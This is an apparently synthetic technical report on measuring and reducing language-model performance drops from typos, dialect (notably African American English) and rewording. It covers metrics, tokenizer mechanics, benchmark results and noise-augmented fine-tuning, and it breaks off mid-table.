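# Making AI assistants robust to typos, dialect and rewording

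## Measuring the gap and what it means to close it

AI assistants answer requests that people write in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Their answers often get worse when people make typos, use the dialect they grew up with, or phrase the same question in different ways.

Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, define robustness as consistent performance "despite variations in inputs, contexts, or underlying data distributions", and they note that the field has no unified way to measure it. Engineers have nevertheless proposed many remedies. They train models on text with errors in it, correct a message before the model reads it, have the model restate a request before answering, or build models that read raw bytes. For dialect, they either teach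 the model to understand it or convert it to the standard language. To compare these remedies, one first needs to know how much performance drops on altered messages and what counts as recovering that loss.

### One request, four versions

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant about a cold flat. The message could arrive in any of these forms:

- Clean: "My landlord hasn't fixed the heater, and it's usually freezing in here. Can I stop paying rent?"
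- Misspelled: "My landlrod hasn't fixed the heater, and it's usualy freezing in here. Can I stop payign rent?"
- Dialectal: "My landlord ain't fixed the heater, and it be freezing in here. Can I stop paying rent?"
- Reworded: "Is it legal to withhold rent while a landlord leaves the heating broken and the flat is cold most of the time?"

All versions of an input call for the same answer. The clean version has correct spelling, keeps its original wording, and is in the standard variety of the language, the form used in most edited writing and hence in most training text. The original wording is just the one the tester started from, and the reworded version is an equally good way to ask.

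The misspelled version contains noise, meaning unintended errors that the tenant would fix on noticing them. The dialectal version is correct African American English (AAE), a variety of American English with its own grammar. In AAE, "it be freezing" means that the room is regularly cold, whereas "it freezing" means that it is cold now. A program that "corrected" *be* to *is* would remove the information that the room is usually cold. The reworded version is a paraphrase, a different wording of the same request.

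An alteration tests robustness only if the right answer stays the same. A typo that turns a rent of $800 into $900 changes the question, and a model that computes with $900 has made no mistake. To check for this, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge samples of the altered questions in *Brittlebench*, a test suite from Meta, and had three human experts also judge samples of the riskiest alterations. The question still held all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

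The rest of this report often uses two technical terms, token and fine-tuning. A language model reads text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are units from a fixed list, often whole words and otherwise parts of words, and a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into them before the model reads it. *Landlord* is usually one token, but *landlrod* is probably not on the list, so the tokenizer splits it into several. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good replies, and it turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that answers.

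### Gap, closure and clean cost

Let C be a model's score on a set of clean messages and P its score on altered versions of the same messages. The score is mostly accuracy, the percentage of right answers. The gap is C − P. With a remedy in place the model has new scores, C′ and P′, and the share of the gap that the remedy removes is

closure = 1 − (C′ − P′) / (C − P)

The clean cost is whatever the remedy loses on clean messages: C − C′ points of accuracy, plus any extra time and money.

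Closing the gap can be very misleading. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 80 on clean messages and 70 on altered ones, and an engineer tries two remedies.

| | Clean | Altered | Gap | Closure | Change on clean | Change on altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 80 | 70 | 10 | | | |
| Remedy A | 80 | 76 | 4 | 60% | 0 | +6 |
| Remedy B | 74 | 70 | 4 | 60% | −6 | 0 |

The percentage of the gap closed is nearly useless without the scores it comes from. Remedies A and B both close 60% of the gap, but with A the model answers six more altered messages in every hundred correctly, while with B it gets six more clean messages wrong and does no better on altered ones. A remedy could even close 100% of the gap by making the model equally bad on clean and altered messages.

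*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different ratio, called recovery, defined as (P′ − P) / (C − P). The target is the clean score from before the remedy, so remedy B correctly gets 0%. But recovery doesn't account for any drop in the clean score. A remedy that lowered the clean score to 70 and raised the altered score to 76 would have the same 60% recovery as A.

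Either ratio also becomes unstable when the gap in the denominator is small. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, a model answered 79% of clean questions correctly and 72% of misspelled ones, which rose to 80% after a repair step. This is a recovery of 114%, and they attribute the excess over 100% to sampling noise. With a gap of seven points, each point on the repaired score changes the ratio by about 14 percentage points.

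A gap compares averages, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose that, out of a hundred answers, typos turn ten from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. The gap is zero, even though twenty answers changed. Consistency measures how often a model gives the same answer to different wordings of a request, whether or not that answer is right, so it captures these changes. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports this pattern for irrelevant text added to the prompt. Individual answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 flipped, while its average accuracy moved by at most half a point at any reasoning setting.

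Romanou and colleagues combine the two ideas. For every question and every version of it they record Y = 1 if the answer is right and Y = 0 if it is wrong, and then they split the variance of these ones and zeros (D stands for the questions, P here for the versions):

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The part Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) is the variance between questions, since some are hard in every version. The part E_D[Var_P(Y | D)] is the average variance within a question. For a single question, this variance is zero if the model gets every version right or every version wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 if the model gets half of them right. Brittleness is the within-question part as a share of the total. It is roughly half for most of the open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that Romanou and colleagues tested, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones,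 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers ran each test once and so could not separate the effect of wording from a model's random variation. They are also shares of the total variance, which is small for a model that rarely errs, so even a large share can be a small amount.

### When a remedy pays

An assistant receives a mixture of clean and altered messages. If q is the share of altered ones, its overall score is (1 − q)C + qP. A remedy that runs on every message changes that score by q(P′ − P) − (1 − q)(C − C′), so it pays if

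q × (gain on altered messages) > (1 − q) × (loss on clean messages)

The break-even share is loss / (gain + loss). A remedy that gains 4 points on altered messages and loses half a point on clean ones breaks even at 0.5 / 4.5, or 11%. If fewer than one message in nine is altered, the remedy lowers the assistant's average score. Remedy A above raises the average score at any q greater than zero, and remedy B never does. Applying a remedy only to messages that look altered avoids part of the loss on clean ones, though it will misclassify some messages.

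The rule treats every right answer as equally valuable, whoever receives it. That seems fair for typos, since nearly everyone makes some. But a person who writes in dialect may do so in most of their messages, so q is close to one for them and close to zero for people who don't. A remedy can therefore fail the rule across all users and still greatly help people who get worse answers every day, such as the AAE speakers for whom the ReDial benchmark documents a gap.

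### How much typing errors cost

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open-weight models on typos from a generator they wrote, called MulTypo. The models were three sizes each of Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute's OLMo, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. MulTypo imitates typing errors on each language's keyboard. It hits a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two adjacent letters typed with different hands, and it is more likely to alter long words. It leaves numbers unchanged, whether in digits or in words, so the right answer stays the same. English-speaking judges found an average of 10 out of 15 of its sentences natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 for random edits that ignored the keyboard.

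The tests cover inference between sentences, multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and translation in twelve languages. They use 10, 40 or 70 typos per hundred words. The lowest rate matters most for assistants because few people mistype 40 words in a hundred.

At 10 typos per hundred words, all three families scored lower at every size. Zhao and colleagues express the losses as a percentage of the clean score, and by that measure larger models are more robust. The smallest instruction-tuned Gemma loses 9.9% and the largest 3.7%. Most of that difference comes from the largest model's higher clean score, because the two lose nearly the same number of points. The smallest falls from about 23.8 to 21.5 and the largest from about 61.4 to 59.1. Among the Qwen models, the middle size loses the most, about 4 points.

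The effect of typos varies far more by task than by model size. At the lowest typo rate, scores on inference between sentences barely fell, whereas Qwen's average on reading comprehension fell from over 50 to about 45. In mathematics, the instruction-tuned Gemma models fell from around 48 to 33 at 40 typos per hundred words. The effect also varies by language. At the lowest rate, Qwen lost 3.5 points in English (62.3 to 58.8) and 6.7 in Bengali (38.3 to 31.6). Gemma's English score rose with typos, from 56.4 to 57.5, which is a good reason to distrust any single difference of about a point.

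Assistants are instruction-tuned models. Tuned models beat base models on clean text, but at 10 or 40 typos per hundred words their scores often drop to the base models' level, and sometimes below it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning "may increase brittleness under noise", and they suspect that the tuning examples are too clean. They are right to say "may", because a model with a higher clean score has more points to lose, so a larger drop does not by itself show that tuning made it more fragile. The comparison does support the conclusion that tuning on ordinary requests does not remove the gap. Worked examples in the prompt do not remove it either, since scores for Gemma and Qwen rose with up to three examples but the gap stayed about the same.

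The size of a gap also depends on how the typos were produced. Zhao and colleagues gave one Gemma model the same mathematics problems with MulTypo's simulated errors, with real errors from Wikipedia's edit history, and with random edits. At 10 errors per hundred words, the model scored 53.8, 53.3 and 46.9 respectively. At 70, it scored 38.8, 16.4 and 12.0. At the lower rate, simulated and real errors gave similar scores, while random edits gave scores six to seven points lower. At the higher rate, the scores differed much more, partly because some of the Wikipedia edits change the meaning.

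High accuracy on clean text does not show that a model is robust. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models at sorting requests by what the user wants. The model with the best accuracy on clean text, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost only 1.3 points. This result is based on only 500 messages and one random draw of typos. In the same test, lower-case typing caused no measurable loss, and missing punctuation caused almost none.

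Some typing errors are specific to a writing system. People type Japanese in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese script, so a single slip can garble a whole word. Typing *sanak* instead of *sanka* ("participation"), for example, produces a meaningless string. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) added five kinds of error to 384 multiple-choice questions and tested eleven models on them. Average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 56.2% with swapped keystrokes and to 54.2% with wrong ones. Choosing the wrong word from several that sound alike can turn "currently" into "original sin", but it lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points because the rest of the question usually made the meaning clear.

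### How much rewording costs

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model answered every question in its original wording and in five paraphrases written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, with the answer options and their order unchanged. On average, a model's answer varied with the wording on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

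To measure the effect on accuracy, they drew a random wording for every question, scored the model, and repeated this 1,000 times. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored better on the original wording than on the typical draw, five scored about the same and one scored worse. The ranking of the models barely changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, stayed above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. The MMLU counts show the direction of the effect but are a poor guide to its size, because scores over thousands of questions vary very little between draws, so even a small drop is enough to put a model among the 28.

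Their data also show why consistency should be measured alongside accuracy. The two had a correlation of 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters but −0.51 among smaller models, where the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Six of the 34 models have practically identical scores on every benchmark, always near the 25% that guessing yields, as one would expect of a model that always picks the same option number and so never contradicts itself.

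Estimates of the loss vary. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, six open-weight models lost at most 1.2 points on average to the kind of paraphrase that hurt them most. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a drop from 61.5% to 56.4% across six models, and to 54.5% for versions that refer to things indirectly. Romanou and colleagues point out that using a language model to write the paraphrases may partly explain the low figures, because the rewriting can smooth out a question and make it easier.

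Memorisation can also distort the gap. Benchmark questions circulate on the web, and a model trained on one may have memorised the answer to that exact wording. Its clean score is then too high, and the gap reflects failed recall rather than trouble with language. Lunardi and colleagues suspect this for older benchmarks, where somewhat more models did worse on paraphrases, though the trend was not significant. Typos can also disrupt recall of a memorised wording. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by testing three Qwen models on 60 competition problems from 2025 and 2026, which are less likely to have been in the training data. In nearly every language, the models' scores still fell as typos increased.

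### How far the gaps apply to frontier models

Most of these models are small by 2026 standards. Some researchers claimed in 2024 that language models had already become robust to noise, a claim that should be most likely to hold for the strongest systems. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with and without its reasoning mode on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. They put one typo in each of 10% of the words, either by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or by swapping two letters. Average accuracy in per cent was as follows.

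| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |

A gap of 9 to 15 points for neighbouring-key errors is far too large to be chance on 400 questions, and, strikingly, reasoning widened it. The gap probably still overstates the problem, because this procedure, unlike MulTypo, can alter numbers. On arithmetic problems with swapped letters, four smaller models went from right to wrong in 77% of cases where a typo changed a number and in 33% of the others. Some of the answers marked wrong were correct for the question as the typo had changed it.

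Romanou and colleagues find smaller losses. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU by about 2%. Their headline figures are higher, 6.5 points for Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, because on each of six benchmarks they take the worst of several word-level alterations, which include deleted function words and extra spaces. Reasoning step by step reduced Opus 4.5's average drop over the three most harmful alterations only slightly, from 2.79 points to 2.38. The worst kind of paraphrase lowered Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in the letters that make up a Korean syllable still lower the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and do so more than missing spaces.

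There is less evidence on how strong models handle dialect. *DialectLLM* (2026) finds that Claude Opus 4.1 struggles to identify which variety of English a user writes, and infers that a model that cannot do this cannot reliably understand the request. That inference is weak, because many people understand a Nigerian or Philippine speaker without being able to say where the speaker comes from. Only comparing a model's answers to matched requests in different dialects would show whether it understands them equally well.

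Frontier models, at least up to GPT-5.4, still have gaps, but for realistic typos in English these may be only a few points, and newer models may have smaller ones. Smaller gaps make remedies harder to justify. If the gap is 2 points, a remedy that raises the score on altered messages to the original clean score gains 2 points on those messages. If it also loses half a point on clean messages, it improves the overall score only if more than one message in five is altered.

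## Why misspelling, dialect and rewording change a model's answer

Typos, dialect and rewording can all lower a model's score, but for different reasons. A typo changes the tokens the model receives. Most words in a message written in African American English (AAE) have ordinary spellings, but some of its words and constructions are rarer in training text. A paraphrase may contain no rare words or constructions. A remedy for one of these causes may therefore do nothing about the others.

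### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

Most tokenizers build their list of tokens with byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single characters and finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large amount of text. It merges the pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the list, and repeats until the list reaches a chosen size. Common words therefore end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the order it learned them.

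Take a toy tokenizer that has learned these five merges:

1. h + e → he
2. e + r → er
3. a + t → at
4. he + at → heat
5. heat + er → heater

It turns the word *heater* into one token:

h e a t e r → he a t e r → he a t er → he at er → heat er → heater

If the tenant hits *y* instead of *t*, the same merges give

h e a y e r → he a y e r → he a y er

and go no further. Merge 3 needs an *a* followed by a *t*, and merges 4 and 5 need the result of merge 3. One wrong letter has replaced one token with four.

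Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of values it learned for that token during training. The vector for *heater* reflects the sentences that contained the word, while the vectors for *he*, *a*, *y* and *er* reflect the many other words that contain those pieces. The model has to work out from the pieces and the rest of the sentence that the message is about a heater. It usually succeeds, or typos would harm its answers far more than they do. Some very common typos may not cause this problem. As Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues point out in *TokSuite* (2026), a tokenizer built on web pages full of "teh" is likely to have a token for it, whereas one built on carefully edited text has to split it.

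Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much noise changes a text's tokens. They counted how many tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the clean sequence into the altered one, and divided by the length of the clean sequence. Dropping 10% of the words gave about 0.1 for each of five tokenizers. Replacing 10% of the characters at random gave between 0.66 and 0.86, 6 to 10 times as much. At higher noise rates, the ratio between the two falls to about 4.

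These ratios compare replacing a given percentage of characters with dropping the same percentage of words, so they overstate the effect of a single typo. Replacing 10% of characters changes about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵), while dropping 10% of words affects only 10% of them. Each changed character alters 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and each dropped word alters 1.0 to 1.7, so one typo alters roughly two to three times as many tokens as one missing word.

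### What the disturbed tokens do to the output

Tao and colleagues then tested 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each sentence, they compared the probabilities a model gave to every possible next token after the clean text and after the noisy text. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they do not overlap at all. With 10% of the characters replaced, it ranged from 0.24 for Llama-2-7B to 0.36 for the two largest models, the 32-billion and 72-billion versions of Qwen2.5, so greater size did not prevent divergence. The researchers tested both a base model and its tuned version in two families, and the tuned version diverged more both times (0.32 against 0.27 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.26 against 0.24 for Llama-2-7B). This fits the suspicion of Zhao and colleagues that instruction tuning makes models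 more brittle, although two pairs are little evidence. A large divergence also need not produce a wrong answer, since the most probable token can stay the same even when the probabilities change.

Tao and colleagues also tested nine embedding models, which turn each sentence into a vector so that a computer can compare sentences by meaning. Many assistants use such a model to look up documents before answering. In a search test, dropping 10% of the words in the queries preserved 92% to 97% of the original ranking quality, but replacing 10% of the characters preserved only 56% to 77%. A typo can therefore harm an assistant's answer before the language model runs, because the search returns the wrong documents. They expect spelling correction to help search more than it helps language models, whose output degrades less sharply.

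Models respond similarly to dropped words but vary more in how they respond to changed characters. Tao and colleagues scaled each model's results to its own value on clean text, then divided the standard deviation across models by the mean. For language models, this spread was 2.0% with dropped words and 4.8% with changed characters. For embedding models, it was 2.2% and 14.2%. An engineer who has measured how typos affect one model therefore can't assume they will affect another the same way.

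They attribute this difference to the tokenizers, which each split misspelled words differently. Embedding models that share a tokenizer vary less (5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another), but such models are often closely related in other ways too. In a better test, they kept the share of damaged characters constant but grouped the damage into longer runs, so it hit fewer words. As the runs grew from 1 to 12 characters, the disturbance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36, and the spread between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. In another test, they trained four models the same way. With 10% of the characters replaced, the model that reads single characters kept 70% of its clean score, compared with 49% to 55% for the three that read ordinary tokens.

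Token disturbance only partly explains how far an edit shifts the model's internal representation. Dropping a word shifts it about three times as far as changing a character, even when both edits alter the same number of tokens. This is presumably because dropping a word removes its meaning, while the pieces of a misspelled word still carry some of theirs. Tao and colleagues therefore call token disturbance a mediator. They did not test paraphrases or languages other than English.

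### How much the choice of tokenizer matters

Commercial models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the tokenizer's effect. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models of about one billion parameters with the same architecture, starting values and mix of training text, but with different tokenizers taken from existing systems. Native speakers of English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish then altered simple questions, such as "The capital of France is", in ways that occur in practice. The table shows how much accuracy some of the models lost, as a percentage of their accuracy on the unaltered questions. "Noise" covers typos, missing characters and spaces, look-alike letters and scanning errors. The names refer to tokenizers, so the row for GPT-4o describes a small model that uses GPT-4o's tokenizer.

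| Tokenizer | Tokens on its list | English spelling and grammar errors | English noise | Noise in other languages | All alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 259 | 4 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 8 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 11 | 15 | 24 | 26 |
| Qwen-3 | 151,646 | 14 | 16 | 23 | 26 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 18 | 14 | 21 | 27 |
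| Average of all 14 | | 11 | 15 | 21 | 24 |

A longer list of tokens does not make a model more robust. TokenMonster has one of the shortest lists, yet its model has the smallest average relative loss of accuracy. The list was built from English text alone, though five of the eleven categories in the average are in other languages. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that cutting a word the same way wherever it occurs helps. Many tokenizers have one token for *hello* and another for *hello* after a space, while TokenMonster treats them alike. However, its model was less accurate on clean questions, so its small relative loss does not make it the best model to use.

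The ByT5 row suggests that changes in how words are split into tokens explain only part of the problem. ByT5 reads bytes, so a wrong letter changes one byte and leaves its neighbours unchanged. It loses only 4% to English spelling and grammar errors, the smallest loss in the set, but it loses 14% with English noise, barely better than the average of 15%. If changed token splits were the only way noise did harm, ByT5 should have done far better with English noise. A misspelled word is also an unusual sequence of letters, which a model that reads bytes still has to recognise.

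Noise does more damage outside English. If someone leaves out the space in the Turkish phrase *gün sayısı* ("day count"), Llama's tokenizer cuts the result into *gü*, *ns*, *ay* and *ısı*. None of these pieces matches an original word, and *ay* on its own means "moon" or "month".

Training larger models with the same tokenizer helped little. Versions with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22% on average, and Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more than size. The evidence for this is stronger for small models than for large ones. The multilingual part of the benchmark has only 40 questions, so a difference of one or two points between tokenizers means little. Real tokenizers also differ in several ways at once, so the comparison shows that the choice of tokenizer matters but not which feature is responsible.

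### Why dialect is more than unusual spelling

The best evidence on dialect comes from *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the ReDial benchmark. The researchers took 1,216 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning from seven existing benchmarks and hired 13 speakers of AAE, which the paper calls AAVE, to rewrite each one as they would naturally put it. Other AAE speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural. People who don't speak AAE checked that numbers, conditions and technical details were preserved, and the researchers also used GPT-4o to check the rewrites. The speakers corrected any that failed.

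Thirteen models, all from 2024 or earlier, then answered both versions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of these models when they were not told to reason step by step.

| Model | Standard English | AAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 |
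| Phi-3-Medium | 51.3 | 45.4 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 38.8 | 27.4 | 11.4 |
| Average of all 13 | 59.7 | 52.9 | 6.8 |

The gap is statistically significant for every model except Llama-3-8B. The average score fell from 63.2 to 56.3 in programming, from 30.2 to 21.2 in planning, and by about six points each in logic and mathematics. The planning problems combine several kinds of reasoning, because the model has to work out how long a set of steps takes if some can run at the same time.

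GPT-4o's large gap comes mostly from planning, where its score fell from 78.3 to 31.2. Planning problems make up a fifth of the benchmark, so this drop accounts for about 9 of the 11.6 points. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its score on the same AAE planning problems rose to 66.2. It must therefore have been able to understand many of the problems it had got wrong. It is not clear why the dialect version led to worse answers without that instruction. GPT-4o may have worked through fewer steps before answering, which would be a change in behaviour rather than a failure to understand.

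Lin and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. The first is that AAE text is just less familiar to the models. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Llama-3.1-70B's average perplexity was 9.4 on the standard prompts and 17.5 on the AAE ones. The researchers then added, deleted and replaced words and characters in the standard prompts until they were at least as hard to predict as the AAE versions. These changes lowered the scores, but Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium still did better on the altered standard prompts than on the AAE ones.

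The second explanation is grammar. Linguists have described many features of AAE precisely enough for a program to insert them into standard sentences. Scores fell as the program inserted more of these features, so grammar contributes. But even at the highest density of features, scores fell less than they did with the prompts people had written.

The program misses some ordinary words used in unfamiliar roles. Lin and colleagues found that the tokens that best distinguish the two sets of prompts include the apostrophe, *gon* and *gotta*, but also *up* and *in*, which no list of AAE features would contain. *Up* and *in* come from phrases such as "wrap it up", which an AAE speaker wrote where the standard prompt has "encode the answer". How often the distinguishing tokens occur in a prompt predicts GPT-4o's losses somewhat better than 12 textbook features of AAE do, with correlations of 0.32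 and 0.26 in absolute value. Both correlations are weak, and even the stronger one accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. The rest has no known explanation.

Some of the gap may come from rewording rather than dialect, because models may have memorised the original wording of well-known benchmarks. Rewriting can also make an instruction less explicit. GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement and did not give the function that name, and it might have made the same mistake with a similarly loose sentence in standard English. A fair control would be a third set of prompts that people had reworded in standard English. Neither the damaged prompts nor the machine-inserted grammar can replace this control, so ReDial shows that AAE speakers who write naturally get worse answers, but not how much of the loss is due to dialect alone.

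Correcting spelling alone is unlikely to help much with dialect. "He don't take no breaks", an example from ReDial, contains no misspelled words, and neither does "wrap it up" or "it be freezing". A corrector could change forms such as *runnin'* or *gon'*, which probably break into less common tokens, but it would leave the grammar and phrasing as they were. A more aggressive corrector would also change the grammar, and could remove meaning that the writer intended.

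### Why a paraphrase can change the answer

With a paraphrase, every word may be familiar and every token common. The answer can still change because a model's choice between answers depends on small differences in score. In a multiple-choice question, the model gives each option a number and picks the highest. If z_y is the score of the right option and z_j the score of another one, the margin is

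M = min over j ≠ y of (z_y − z_j)

which is the distance between the right option and its closest rival. Suppose that a model gives the right option 5.0 and the runner-up 4.8. The margin is 0.2, and a rewording that moves the two scores towards each other by 0.5 makes the model choose wrongly. On a question with a margin of 4, the same shift would change nothing.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B on MMLU questions and six altered versions of each, which restructured sentences or added irrelevant material. When a model had answered the original question correctly, the altered versions led to a wrong answer 8.1% of the time for Qwen and 7.2% for Gemma. In a second test, on logic questions with mostly milder changes, the figures were 2.5% and 2.1%. These percentages don't measure the gap in accuracy between original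 and altered questions, because they leave out cases where an alteration turned a wrong answer into a right one.

The margin on the original wording predicts many of these failures. When a version that failed and one that didn't are picked at random, the failed version comes from the question with the smaller margin 87% of the time for Qwen and 79% for Gemma. Hu and colleagues raised these figures to 95% and 91% by also measuring how far the rewording shifted the model's internal state in one of the later layers, and how much the next few layers enlarged or reduced that shift. On the logic questions, the margin alone reached 96% for Qwen, though there were only 15 failures to predict.

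The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. In 72 cases where a rewording had led Qwen to a wrong answer, Hu and colleagues moved the model's internal state halfway back to its value on the original wording. This restored the right answer in 51% of cases, compared with 3% when they moved the state equally far in a random direction. The useful direction was different for each question, so there may be no single "paraphrase effect" for engineers to remove.

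In many of these failures, the model seems to have scored the right and wrong answers almost equally. Hu and colleagues gave Qwen reworded logic questions with the answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewordings that led to an error, 28 did so in only one order and none in all four. If Qwen had misunderstood a rewording, it should have failed in every order. It seems more likely that wording and order each shift the scores a little, and that the answer changes when the shifts add up. The MMLU results are consistent with this. Qwen failed at least one altered version of 93 questions, and for 92 of them it answered another altered version correctly.

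The rewordings may have changed the meaning of some questions, but this does not appear to explain the failures. Hu and colleagues used a language model to help screen 600 altered questions, and it rejected every example from three of the six types of alteration. Among the screened questions that Qwen had originally answered correctly, it failed on 8.6% of the altered versions that passed the screening and 7.4% of those that did not. The screening was preliminary, and no human has independently verified it.

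Following an altered text through a model layer by layer might show why the answer changes. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, did this for six kinds of alteration, mainly in GPT-2, a model from 2019. Their results confirm that familiar words can change the output. When they replaced 5% of the words with synonyms from a dictionary database, GPT-2's continuation differed from its continuation of the original text by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they mistyped 5% of the characters, the difference was 0.51. Dictionary synonyms don't always fit the sentence, so some of the 0.13 may reflect changes of meaning.

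Chan and colleagues tried to locate the damage by taking the output of one attention head at a time (a component that passes information between positions in the text) from the run on clean text and inserting it into the run on altered text. Heads that tend to copy earlier words into the output brought the most recovery. The technique requires both texts to have the same number of tokens, so they could apply it only to randomly replaced and shuffled tokens, and the results are less informative about paraphrases. They also point out that these heads may be influential in general, in which case copying would not explain the recovery. Their measures often give conflicting results. For example, replacing 30% of the tokens changed GPT-2's continuations almost as much as replacing 30% of the words did, but it worsened the model's predictions much more.

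Nobody has yet explained why one wording pushes a model towards a wrong answer and another does not. Hu and colleagues can predict many failures, but only after running the reworded question through the model and comparing the model's internal state with its state on the original question. When they fully restored the original state at one point in a late layer, 19% of 187 wrong answers stayed wrong, so the wording must also act through other parts of the computation. They tested only multiple-choice questions, and open-ended answers may fail in other ways. All this makes it hard to fix the underlying cause. Asking a model to restate a request replaces one wording with another, which may have a larger or smaller margin.

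## Training on misspelled and garbled text

Developers tune language models mostly on well-written requests, so the models are rarely trained on misspelled ones. In noise-augmented training, engineers add artificial errors to part of the training text and train the model to respond as if the errors weren't there, so that it answers a question about a *landlrod* as it would one about a *landlord*. This method changes only the training, so it doesn't add to the time or cost of each answer.

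### Damage the request, keep the answer clean

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the kinds of error, such as swapped letters, missing words or words in the wrong order.
2. Choose two rates: how many of the training examples to damage, and how many words in each.
3. Damage the inputs and leave the target answers alone.
4. Train as usual.

In instruction tuning, each example consists of a request x and a reply y. Ordinary tuning raises P(y | x), the probability the model gives to the reply after reading the request. Noise-augmented tuning raises P(y | x̃), where x̃ is a damaged copy of x. For instance, a tenant's misspelled question about withholding rent has the same well-spelled answer as the clean version.

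The answers in the training data must stay clean and correct because the model learns to imitate them. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares several kinds of damage to that data. Wrong labels did by far the most harm, lowering performance by 21% on average, while typos mostly raised accuracy a little.

For instruction tuning, it is enough to garble the requests and leave the answers clean. Continued pretraining, which is more next-token training on raw text, has no such separation. The model learns to produce the same text it reads, so ordinary training on text that contains *landlrod* teaches it to write *landlrod*. Continued pretraining on noisy text therefore needs a different training target.

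### Tuning on garbled instructions closes little of the gap

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tested this kind of training at the instruction-tuning stage on four base models: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. They combined three public collections into a set of 122,806 instructions with replies. They then made five versions of the set, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions damaged, and tuned each model on each version.

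The researchers damaged instructions in six ways, using each equally often. They removed function words such as *the* and *of*, or they shuffled, deleted, replaced, inserted or misspelled words, in each case affecting about a quarter of the instruction. They used BERT, a small language model, to pick replacements and insertions that fit the context. Many of the examples also include a passage to work on, such as a paragraph to summarise, which the researchers left intact.

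The table gives scores on MMLU, a 57-subject exam, with five worked examples in the prompt. "Damaged" means the researchers damaged every test instruction in one of the same six ways.

| Model | Tuned on clean instructions: clean / damaged | Gap | Tuned on damaged instructions: clean / damaged | Gap | Closure |
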